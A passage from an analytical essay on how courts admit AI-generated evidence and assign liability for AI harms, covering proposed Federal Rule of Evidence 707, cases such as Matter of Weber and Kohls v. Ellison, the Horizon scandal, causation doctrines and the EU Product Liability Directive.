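The committee itself proposed a new rule, numbered 707. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if Rule 702 would apply to the same opinion from a person. The rule made an exception for "simple scientific instruments". The judiciary's main rules committee voted in June 2025 to publish the draft. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025) reports that the Justice Department cast the only vote against. The public could comment from August 2025 until 16 February 2026.

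The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers favoured the rule because, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

Many critics thought the draft covered too much. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* notes that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, raised this objection. Faxes, e-mails and data copied from a phone are all machine-generated in some sense, and few people would want a hearing on the reliability of each one. It was also unclear what counted as a simple instrument.

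Others thought the rule unnecessary. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Justice Department told the committee that judges can already ask for an expert when they need one. A careful judge can do so, but the existing rules don't clearly require it. Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) found only a few reported decisions on AI evidence, which show considerable uncertainty about how the usual rules apply.

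The Justice Department also considered the rule premature, because parties weren't yet offering AI evidence without experts. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness argued that they were unlikely to start because it would be risky for them. Federal public defenders disagreed and said they were already seeing it happen. Nicole Owens, a defender from Idaho, thought a plain copy of a phone's contents might need no expert, but an AI tool's conclusions about patterns and relationships in those contents should face closer scrutiny. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since prosecutors are likely to offer such evidence and defenders to face it. But the defenders' claim is easier to test because they can point to actual cases.

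The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that a rule against unreliable evidence would let more of it in. If a rule sets a standard for AI evidence offered without expert testimony, lawyers may conclude that they don't need an expert. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right about what the rules permit, but a published procedure could still encourage lawyers to try something they had previously avoided.

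The committee considered a redraft in May 2026 that responded to several of these points:

| | Draft published in August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | Machine-generated output that amounts to an expert opinion | AI output that amounts to an expert opinion |
| Exception | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that judges can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
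| Expert to show reliability | Not specifically required | Ordinarily required |
| Warning the other side before trial | Mentioned only in the accompanying note | Required by the rule |

Committee members preferred this version but decided not to publish it yet. The changes were substantial enough to require another round of public comment, and members first wanted advice from technical experts and practising lawyers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), published that month, any version would need more than three years to take effect.

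The committee planned the discussion for its meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026, but the project's prospects now look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules amid concerns about burdens on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI. The main rules committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*. Ontario has been moving faster. Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported that the province expected the text of its own rules in November.

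### Explanation or test results?

The committee considered three redrafts, which differed mainly in what they required of experts. One always required an expert to establish that the AI was reliable. Another also required an expert at the trial, so that the other side would have someone to cross-examine. The version that members preferred ordinarily required an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence", but let the judge rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

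The note makes this only partly a choice between explanations and test results. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached a result, judges should usually find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. But an expert can overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and presenting studies of its error rate. An expert could therefore persuade a judge to admit a result without knowing why the system gave it, though the redraft ordinarily requires a person who can defend the tests.

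That is a sensible demand, because a low overall error rate can conceal how little testing was done on a particular group. Suppose a company tests a face-matching program on 300 pairs of photographs and finds no errors. If the pairs are a fair sample, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. But if only 15 of the pairs show people of the defendant's age and ethnic group, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate for that group is below about 18%. An expert who knew the study could admit this under questioning, whereas a one-page certificate might give only the overall rate.

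In its note, the committee tells judges to look for this kind of problem by asking whether the training data represents the people involved in the case, whether testers used conditions similar to those of the case, whether anyone can reproduce the result, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined the system. Durán and Formanek would trust a computer simulation on similar grounds. The pneumonia model shows why these questions matter, since its accuracy on past patients was little evidence of its accuracy for patients whom hospitals treated differently.

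Access to a program's code doesn't necessarily lead to a better explanation of its results. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court allowed a murder defendant's experts to examine TrueAllele, a program that estimates whether a mixed sample includes a particular person's DNA. The code had about 170,000 lines, which its developer estimated would take eight and a half years to read. The court also gave the experts access to test records and bug reports, which may have been more useful.

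Courts already accept some human opinions that cannot be fully explained. Fingerprint examiners can point to features that two prints share, but the final decision that the prints match is the examiner's own judgment. In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to the US president argued that the way to find out whether such methods work is to give examiners prints from known sources and count their mistakes. In one such study, 169 examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different people, and wrongly excluded a match in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same person. If such a study can support an examiner's testimony, a good study of a program should also lend some support to the program's results.

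The stronger reason to want an expert is that, once the judge admits the evidence, the other side may need someone to cross-examine. Under the preferred redraft, a party might satisfy the judge with an expert before trial and then show the jury the AI output alone. The note concedes that the output may be harder to attack than a person's testimony, and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that a machine is right. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which campaigns on court rules for companies and the lawyers who defend them, wanted the October conference to consider whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine (*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*). A warning seems a weak substitute for cross-examination, since people in the experiments described earlier often followed a chatbot's wrong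 answers even after learning that it made mistakes.

### A damages estimate checked with Copilot

Matter of Weber, decided by a New York court in October 2024, was a dispute over how a trustee had managed a family trust. One side's expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust would have earned if the trustee had invested its money differently. He testified that he had used Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, to check his calculations. He couldn't remember what he had typed, and couldn't say what sources the chatbot had used or how it worked.

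The judge, Jonathan Schopf, asked Copilot himself what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. On three computers, it returned $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000, none of which matched Ranson's figure. Schopf acknowledged that the differences were small, but held that any variation cast doubt on the tool. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the evidence should go through a hearing under the Frye test.

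The past return on a fund has one correct answer once everyone agrees on fees and dates, so at least two of the three answers must have been wrong, even though they differ by only about 0.3%. Two human experts might differ by more than that on the value of a house, because valuing a house takes judgment. Ranson and the court could both have checked the figure better with the fund's published returns and a spreadsheet.

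Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. Its answer, that experts should verify them, was good advice but didn't show whether the figures were right. Repeating the calculation was the useful part of the judge's experiment.

The decision is a limited guide to AI evidence because Schopf found other faults in the damages estimate and Ranson had used Copilot only as a check. An expert who couldn't remember how he had checked his figures would have had difficulty even with a calculator. The hearing requirement, however, holds AI to a stricter standard, since Ranson would have needed no such hearing if he had asked a colleague to check his figures.

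### An expert with invented sources

Minnesota passed a law against using deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) to influence elections. In Kohls v. Ellison, a maker of political parody videos and a state legislator challenged the law in federal court. The state's attorney general defended it with a sworn declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation and technology. The declaration cited two academic articles that didn't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

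Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o while drafting. He had left himself notes to add citations, and he believed the tool had treated the notes as instructions. He stood by his conclusions and offered a corrected version, but in January 2025 the judge, Laura Provinzino, refused to consider either version. She accepted that the mistake was unintentional, but held that false citations in a sworn statement had destroyed his credibility with the court.

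Provinzino didn't need a special test for AI because Hancock was a human expert who had sworn that the declaration was true, and part of it was false. Her decision treats him much as Castel treated the lawyers in Mata, except that she excluded his evidence instead of fining him. She also suggested that a lawyer's duty of reasonable inquiry may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified the results.

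The judge had good reason to discard a leading researcher's opinion over three references, even if that seems wasteful when the court could have compared his conclusions with the genuine literature. A court relies on an expert because it can't easily judge the subject itself. If the judge has to check every statement in a declaration before using it, the expert's oath has lost much of its value. Excluding the declaration also gives other experts a strong reason to look up their references, and it adds little work for those who already do.

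### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Britain's most serious failure involved ordinary accounting software. From 1999 the Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon system in its branches. Sub-postmasters, the independent contractors who ran many of these branches, had to make good any missing money. When Horizon showed shortfalls that they couldn't explain, the Post Office often accused them of theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant.

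English law once required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before using its records. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended scrapping this requirement. It thought that the rule had become impractical and that most computer errors are either obvious or due to wrong data entered by a person. Parliament repealed the requirement in a 1999 act. Courts then fell back on a rebuttable presumption, treating a computer as having worked correctly unless there was evidence that it hadn't.

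In principle a defendant only had to produce some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution then had to show that the system was reliable. But the best evidence was in records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office, including a log of known errors. Misra's lawyers asked for more data before her trial but didn't get all of it. In 2019, after hundreds of sub-postmasters had sued together, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament cancelled hundreds more in 2024.

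Even a system that is nearly always right can be a bad basis for an accusation. Suppose it runs in 10,000 branches and, in a given year, creates a false shortfall in 1% of them, while theft causes a real one in another 1%. The system is right about 99% of the branches. But investigators look only at the 200 branches with shortfalls, and in half of those nobody stole anything. A presumption based on how computers usually perform does not account for this much higher error rate among the accused.

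The old requirement might not have prevented the convictions. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, decided that a witness didn't need to be a computer expert to satisfy the requirement, and accepted a store detective's testimony that a shop's tills had been working. A Post Office employee could probably have given similar evidence about Horizon. In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed requiring parties to disclose known faults, error reports and security audits instead. If these showed a problem, the party relying on the computer would have to prove that the problem hadn't affected the case.

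The Ministry of Justice consulted on changing the presumption in criminal cases from January to April 2025, but the government had not changed the law by that summer. Reform is difficult because almost every prosecution now involves records from phones, cameras or other devices, and prosecutors can't call a programmer to vouch for each one. The American committee had the same difficulty when it tried to exempt simple instruments.

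Horizon was not an AI system. Its engineers could trace many of its faults, but the sub-postmasters struggled to get the records. With a machine-learning system, a defendant might obtain every record and still be unable to show why one result was wrong, so the presumption would be even harder to rebut.

### Are courts stricter with machines than with people?

A human bookkeeper who said that Misra had taken the money would have had to explain the entries in court. The English presumption required no such explanation for Horizon's entries, so it set a lower standard for the computer than for a person. Kohls kept the standard the same, while Weber raised it, at least for experts who rely on AI tools in that court.

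The redraft of Rule 707 is harder to classify. It sets the same four requirements as the rule for human experts, but its note is stricter about results that nobody can explain. The redraft could still be more lenient at trial, because jurors might see the AI's conclusion without hearing anyone answer questions about it. If the judiciary shelves the rule, judges will continue to decide case by case, and some may admit an AI's conclusions without examining the method, which they would not do for a person's conclusions.

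A stricter standard for AI could also make verdicts less accurate if the human alternative is worse. In 2015 the FBI reported that its examiners had made scientifically unsound statements about hair comparisons in 257 of 268 trials where their testimony had helped the prosecution. The examiners gave explanations, and defence lawyers could cross-examine them. If a court excluded a well-tested program and heard such an examiner instead, it would be choosing an explanation over better evidence, the mistake London warned doctors against.

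It is better to compare what the two sides can find out. A company being sued can usually hire someone to test the other side's software, but a defendant with a public defender may not be able to, and some developers restrict who may examine their products. The committee's redraft tells judges to consider whether the opponent has access to the system, for example through a research licence, but doesn't require them to exclude the evidence if the opponent has no access.

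## How can a court find the cause and set damages when the mechanism is unknown?

After admitting the evidence, the court still has to decide whether the defendant caused the harm and how much the claimant should receive. Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act or product, a test called but-for causation. In American and English civil cases, the claimant has to show a probability above 50% that it wouldn't have.

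The test can defeat a claim even when the defendant was plainly careless. In Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital, an English case from the 1960s, a hospital doctor sent home a night watchman who had been vomiting since drinking some tea. The watchman died of arsenic poisoning a few hours later. The judge found that the doctor was negligent but that the hospital couldn't have given the antidote in time to save him, so his widow received nothing.

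### Where opacity gets in the way

Suppose a hospital uses an AI triage tool to rate how urgently patients need care. The tool rates a man as low priority, and he dies in the waiting room. His family has to show that a sound tool would have rated him higher, that the staff would then have treated him sooner, and that earlier treatment would have saved him. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 51%, just over the 50% threshold the family must pass to win. If each is 75% likely, the chance is about 42% and the family loses.

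Opacity mainly affects the first step. In ordinary software, an expert may be able to find a faulty line of code, correct it and run the patient's data again. A machine-learning model has no such line because its answer depends on a huge number of values that training adjusted together, so nobody can remove the fault without changing anything else. The developer could train a better model, but several equally good models might give different answers for this man.

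An unknown mechanism doesn't always defeat the claim. Under the but-for test, the court decides whether events would have gone differently, and that can sometimes be established without knowing the mechanism. If the hospital kept the patient's data and the version of the model it used, an expert can correct one item, such as a mistyped blood pressure, and see whether the rating changes. The family's case is much harder to prove if nobody kept the records, or if the complaint is about the model as a whole and there is no sound version to compare it with.

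### Cases decided without a mechanism

Courts have long dealt with missing explanations. In Byrne v Boadle (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a window in Liverpool and hit a man. He couldn't show what anyone had done wrong. The judges held that barrels don't normally roll out of warehouses unless somebody is careless, so the owner had to prove otherwise. Lawyers call this inference res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

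The inference is sound when carelessness makes an accident much more likely. Suppose one warehouse in ten is run carelessly and a barrel falls there on one day in 10,000, while at a carefully run warehouse a barrel falls on one day in a million. Carelessly run warehouses then account for about 92% of falling barrels. AI tools rarely fit this pattern as well. Even a carefully built triage tool will rate some patients wrongly, so a single wrong rating is only weak evidence that the developer was careless.

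An American jury has drawn a similar inference about software. In 2007 a Toyota Camry sped up on a highway exit in Oklahoma and crashed, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger. The claimants' experts examined the throttle code and found faults that could make a car accelerate by itself. They couldn't prove that this had happened in Bookout's car, because such a fault would have left no trace. But long skid marks suggested that she had been trying to stop. In 2013 the jury awarded $3 million, although NASA engineers had studied Toyota's electronics and found no such cause.

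Sometimes the claimant knows what caused the damage but not who was responsible. In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters in California fired carelessly in the direction of a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Each was equally likely to have fired the pellet, so the claimant couldn't show that either was more than 50% likely to have done so. The court thought it fairer for the two careless hunters to bear this uncertainty than for their victim to, so it shifted the burden of proof and made each hunter liable unless he could show that the pellet wasn't his.

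Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980) extended this idea to an industry. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed tumours. About 200 companies had made DES, and she didn't know which had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it hadn't made the pills. If a company with 20% of the market caused 200 of 1,000 injuries, it would pay a fifth of the damages in all 1,000 cases, which is about the same as paying in full for the 200 injuries it caused.

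That arithmetic works only if every company sold the same drug, and AI models aren't interchangeable. If patients had used chatbots from several companies and nobody knew which one had given a harmful answer, a company's market share would be a poor guide to its share of the harm, because one model might make ten times as many dangerous mistakes as another. A court could adjust the shares for error rates if someone had measured them.

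English judges faced a related problem with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The workers in Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002) had breathed in asbestos dust while working for several employers, and doctors couldn't tell whose dust had started the disease. The House of Lords held each careless employer liable because each had materially increased the risk. Four years later, in Barker v Corus, the Lords decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament quickly reversed that decision for mesothelioma, so a victim can again recover full damages from any one liable employer.

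The victim of a triage error is more like the baby in Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority (1988). Doctors gave a premature baby too much oxygen, and he lost most of his sight. The oxygen could have caused this, but so could four other conditions common in premature babies. The House of Lords refused to presume that the oxygen was to blame. In Summers, Sindell and Fairchild, somebody's wrongdoing had almost certainly caused the harm, and the courts had to choose among wrongdoers. A patient who dies after a bad AI rating was already ill, and the illness might have killed him anyway.

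### From the risk in a group to one person's case

A cancer that a chemical caused usually looks just like one that would have occurred anyway. In such cases, courts often rely on studies of how much the exposure raises risk in a group. RR, or relative risk, is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. The probability of causation, the chance that one exposed person's harm was due to the exposure, is then

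(RR − 1) / RR

If 30 of 1,000 exposed people fall ill, compared with 20 of 1,000 unexposed people, the relative risk (RR) is 1.5. The exposed group has 10 more cases than the unexposed group, so the chance that the exposure caused any one of its 30 cases is one third.

We can also apply the formula to the earlier question about an asthma patient who dies of pneumonia after a hospital followed a model's advice and sent him home. In that example, 5% of such patients die in intensive care and 20% would die at home, so RR is 4 and the probability that being sent home caused the death is 75%. The family could pass the but-for test without anyone explaining how the model worked.

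The probability passes 50% only when RR is above 2. When the Daubert case went back to the appeals court in 1995, the judges required evidence that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects, and the families lost because they had none. Some other American courts accept a lower figure if something about the claimant makes the exposure a more likely cause, such as the absence of other risk factors. English law departs furthest from the threshold in mesothelioma cases. In Sienkiewicz v Greif (2011), an employer had raised a woman's risk of the disease by 18%. The formula gives a probability of about 15%, but the Supreme Court held the employer liable in full.

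The formula depends on several assumptions, including that the two groups are alike apart from the exposure. If hospitals with sicker patients were more likely to buy the triage tool, the tool will look deadlier than it is. The formula also assumes that the claimant resembles the people in the study. If a doctor knows that a patient arrived with a fatal injury, that fact is better evidence about the patient than any average.

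Another assumption is that the exposure never helps anyone. Suppose the triage tool saves 5 of the 20 patients who would otherwise have died and kills 15 others. The total is still 30 deaths, so the formula still attributes a third of them to the tool, but the tool caused half. The formula also misses people whose deaths the exposure only hastened. A patient who would have died within the month anyway, but died on the second day because of the tool, doesn't add to the month's total. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins showed that for these reasons the formula can greatly understate how often an exposure contributed to the harm.

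Finally, the study has to be large enough. With 1,000 patients in each group, a difference between 30 deaths and 20 could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for RR runs from about 0.86 to 2.6, so the data are consistent with the tool saving lives and with it causing most of the deaths in its group. With 10,000 patients in each group and the same death rates, the interval would run from about 1.26 to 1.79, and the probability of causation from about 20% to 44%. A court could then be fairly confident that the tool had caused some deaths, but that it probably hadn't caused the death of any particular patient.

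### What the triage company would pay

Suppose the figures are accurate and the assumptions hold. Of 1,000 patients, 20 die without the tool, and a court values each death at $300,000. Under an all-or-nothing rule, every family receives $300,000 if the probability of causation is above 50%, and nothing otherwise. Under a proportional rule, every family receives $300,000 multiplied by that probability.

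| | 30 deaths with the tool | 60 deaths with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 1.5 | 3 |
| Probability of causation | One third | Two thirds |
| Harm the tool caused | $3 million | $12 million |
| Company pays under the all-or-nothing rule | Nothing | $18 million |
| Company pays under the proportional rule | $3 million | $12 million |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the company pays too little at or below the threshold and too much above it. With 40 deaths, the probability is exactly one half, so the company pays nothing for $6 million of harm. With 41 deaths, it pays $12.3 million for $6.3 million of harm.

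The choice of rule affects how much the company will spend on safety. If the tool causes ten extra deaths and a $1 million repair would prevent them all, the repair is clearly worth making. But it would save the company nothing in damages under the all-or-nothing rule, compared with $3 million under the proportional rule.

The proportional rule gets the total right but pays almost every family the wrong amount. With 30 deaths, each family receives $100,000. The 10 families who lost someone because of the tool should have received $300,000 each, and the other 20 should have received nothing. The errors total $4 million, half underpayment and half overpayment. The all-or-nothing rule would pay nobody, leaving 10 families short by $300,000 each, for a total error of $3 million. With 60 deaths, the errors total $8 million under the proportional rule and $6 million under the all-or-nothing rule.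 The legal scholar David Kaye made this general point in 1982 in defence of the more-likely-than-not standard.

The better rule therefore depends partly on whether a court cares more about compensating each family correctly or about making the company pay for the harm it does. A further defence of the all-or-nothing rule is that, in unrelated lawsuits, some claimants have strong evidence and others weak, so some defendants pay too much and others too little. That defence fails when one tool rates thousands of patients and the only evidence is the same statistic, because every case then comes out the same way and the errors all favour the same side. In 1984 David Rosenberg, a law professor, argued for proportional liability in mass-exposure cases, largely because of its effect on companies' incentives. His argument seems to fit widely used AI tools well.

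Proportional payment has practical drawbacks too. A family wouldn't spend $150,000 on experts to win $100,000, so families would have to combine their claims. More people would also be able to sue, including many whom the tool hadn't harmed.

Some courts already award proportional damages for a lost chance. The highest court in Massachusetts allowed them in Matsuyama v. Birnbaum (2008), where a doctor had missed a man's stomach cancer. The jury found that the man had a 37.5% chance of surviving at the time and valued the full loss at $875,000, so his family received $328,125. The House of Lords rejected a similar English claim by three votes to two in Gregg v Scott (2005), where a doctor's delay had reduced a patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The patient lost because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment.

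Britain's nuclear industry has gone further by agreement. Since 1982, employers and unions have run a compensation scheme for workers who develop cancer after exposure to radiation. It pays in full when the probability that radiation caused the cancer is at least 50%, and in part when it is between 20% and 50%. The scheme works because scientists have good estimates of how dose affects risk and employers recorded each worker's dose, whereas few users of AI tools keep comparable records.

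### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, keeps the all-or-nothing approach but makes it easier for victims to prove their case. Its original text covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), a correction to the German version, also includes products put on the market on 9 December. Earlier products stay under the old rules, although a substantial later update can count as a new product.

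The directive defines software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. Information is not a product, which may complicate claims over chatbots. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on a case against an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A triage rating seems to be part of how the software works, but courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad medical advice is a malfunction or information.

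The maker is liable without fault, so a victim has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public can reasonably expect, or as the law requires. A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" can't make a defective product safe, and makers can't use a contract to escape liability to the victim. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

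The defect must have caused the damage, so the right comparison is with the same tool without the defect. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 patients die without any tool and 30 die with the defective one, but only 12 would have died with a sound version. Comparing the defective tool with no tool gives a probability of causation of one third. Comparing it with the sound version gives 60%, because the defect caused 18 of the 30 deaths. The family then passes the 50% threshold if it can show how well a sound version would have worked. Pointing to a better competing product isn't enough, because a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

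### Disclosure and presumptions

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The maker may have to compile new documents from material it holds and present them in an understandable form. Judges must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The sub-postmasters in the Horizon cases needed this kind of access to the log of known errors, although the directive would not have covered their prosecutions or financial losses.

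Article 10 adds a series of presumptions, all of which the maker can rebut.

| If | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose evidence it was required to disclose | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary or foreseeable use | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
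| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The presumption about malfunctions resembles res ipsa loquitur, and the directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes. The California Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 1944 in Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Company, where an exploding bottle had injured a waitress. The presumption about safety rules also covers products that can't log their own operation where the law requires it, so a maker can't benefit from leaving out a record it had a duty to keep.

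The last presumption in the table deals most directly with opacity. Courts can take into account that a product uses machine learning, or that proving the causal link would require explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that proof is too difficult, but doesn't have to prove the difficulty or explain which features of the AI cause it. Otherwise, a claimant would have to understand the system to show that it was impossible to understand.

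### Do the presumptions lower the standard of proof?

The claimant still formally bears the burden of proof, and the European Union says it aims to ease that burden without reversing it. The practical effect depends on what "likely" means, since the directive gives no figure, and on how much proof a country required before. German judges normally have to be sure enough to set their doubts aside, even if some doubt remains, so "likely" would clearly lower the standard for them. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the last presumption will make little difference there if "likely" means more than 50%.

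Applying both parts of that presumption can lower the standard more than it appears to. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a tool was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the injury. The chance that both are true is only 36%, so a court could award full damages for an injury that the defect probably didn't cause. Ordinary civil trials have the same weakness when judges consider each element separately, but a presumption makes it harder to notice because the court no longer has to be convinced of either element.

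In the triage example, with 30 deaths, a court might decide that a one-third chance of causation isn't "likely" and award nothing. If it did presume causation, the company could use the same statistics to argue that each patient had a two-thirds chance of dying anyway. But the directive doesn't specify how strong a rebuttal has to be, so a court that wanted evidence about each patient might reject that argument and order the company to pay $9 million. Neither outcome matches the $3 million of harm, because presumptions can move the threshold for liability but don't remove it.

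Industry groups have complained about this uncertainty, and one of them, the European Justice Forum, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). Draft laws in Sweden and Finland would drop the word "excessive", so that ordinary difficulties in proving a case might be enough. It's not clear that the two countries can do this, because the directive generally forbids countries to give consumers more or less protection than it does.

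### Do they reward makers who can explain their systems?

A presumption of causation probably gives developers a financial reason to build the readable models that Rudin recommends, at least where such models work as well. Suppose a court presumes that a defect caused all 30 deaths. A maker that can trace its tool's ratings might show that the defect affected only 12 of these patients. That would rebut the presumption for the other 18, and the maker would owe at most $3.6 million instead of $9 million. A maker whose tool nobody can explain may have to pay for all 30 deaths.

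But a maker doesn't always need to explain its system to rebut a presumption. It could run each patient's data through a corrected version and show that the rating would have been the same. It could also produce a randomized trial in which patients did no worse with the tool. Makers that keep old versions, log their tools' answers and test the tools against a proper comparison group will be better able to rebut the presumption, whether or not they understand the mechanism. That seems right, because good tests are often better evidence than an explanation.

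A court might still accept an explanation that is convincing but wrong, such as a second program's account of why the tool gave a rating. Judges should ask whether the explanation correctly predicts what the tool does when someone changes the patient's data. A maker may also prefer not to find out how many people its tool harms. Article 9 lets claimants obtain evidence the maker already has, but doesn't require the maker to run a new trial. A maker that suspects 60 deaths instead of 20 could avoid the study that would prove it and hope that no claimant can show a causal link is likely.

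### The maker's defences

A maker can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. This defence is much weaker for software, because it doesn't apply if the defect came from an update, a missing safety update or software the maker still controlled. A company that runs its AI tool on its own servers will therefore find it hard to blame a later change. A maker also isn't liable if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect.

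The most important defence for opaque systems is the development risk defence. It protects a maker that proves nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. What the maker itself knew is irrelevant. People can discover a defect without being able to explain it. A tester can find that a tool underrates asthma patients by running examples of such patients through it, even if nobody knows why. An AI company might argue that nobody could have foreseen a failure because nobody understands how the model works, but this doesn't show that the defect was undiscoverable. The defence should succeed only if no reasonable method of testing could have exposed the fault. For a tool that the maker still controls, the relevant knowledge also includes what scientists learn after the sale, so the defence should get weaker as testing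 methods improve.

Countries can also limit this defence. According to Faegre Drinker, as of June 2026 Finland planned to leave it out, while Germany planned to keep it for everything except genetically engineered products.

### Which countries have adopted the rules?

The 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. By early December, at least four had done so. Reed Smith's *EU product liability directive where things stand with member state transposition* reports that Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The act is Germany's first comprehensive revision of product liability since 1989, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

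Many other countries were still working on drafts in the summer. Some may have finished since, but others will be late. Januschewsky found that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. A directive doesn't by itself create duties for private companies, so a victim in a late country can't simply sue a developer under it. National judges have to interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they can't rewrite that law. For a time, the maker of an AI tool could therefore face different rules for the same tool in different countries.

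### Losses that nobody can claim under the directive

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. Victims can also claim income they lose as a result of any of these. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination on their own. For example, a carpenter can claim lost wages if he is too ill to work because an AI tool recommended the wrong dose of a drug, but he can't claim for a bankruptcy caused by a tool's bad tax advice.

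This leaves out most of the professional failures described earlier. A client who loses a case because of invented citations and a government that pays for an unreliable report usually lose money. If an engineer's faulty calculation damages a factory, the factory's owner can't claim either, though an injured worker can. The same gap affects users whose AI agents spend money for them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will have to bear any losses.

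People with such losses can still sue under a contract or for negligence, but without the directive's presumptions. A client suing over an AI-assisted report may therefore have to prove what the directive lets a court presume for an injured patient. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, but the European Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*.

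## Who should have checked, and who should pay?

A client who loses money because of an AI-assisted report first has to decide whom to sue. The developer trained the model and usually knows most about how often it is wrong. The deployer is the business that uses the model, such as a hospital that buys a triage tool or an airline that adds a chatbot to its website. The professional, perhaps an engineer or a lawyer, relied on the answer and may have signed it. A lawyer who practises alone can be both deployer and professional. The person harmed often didn't know that anyone had used AI.

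With so many parties involved, everyone may escape responsibility, or the wrong person may bear all of it.

### Nobody, or the nearest person?

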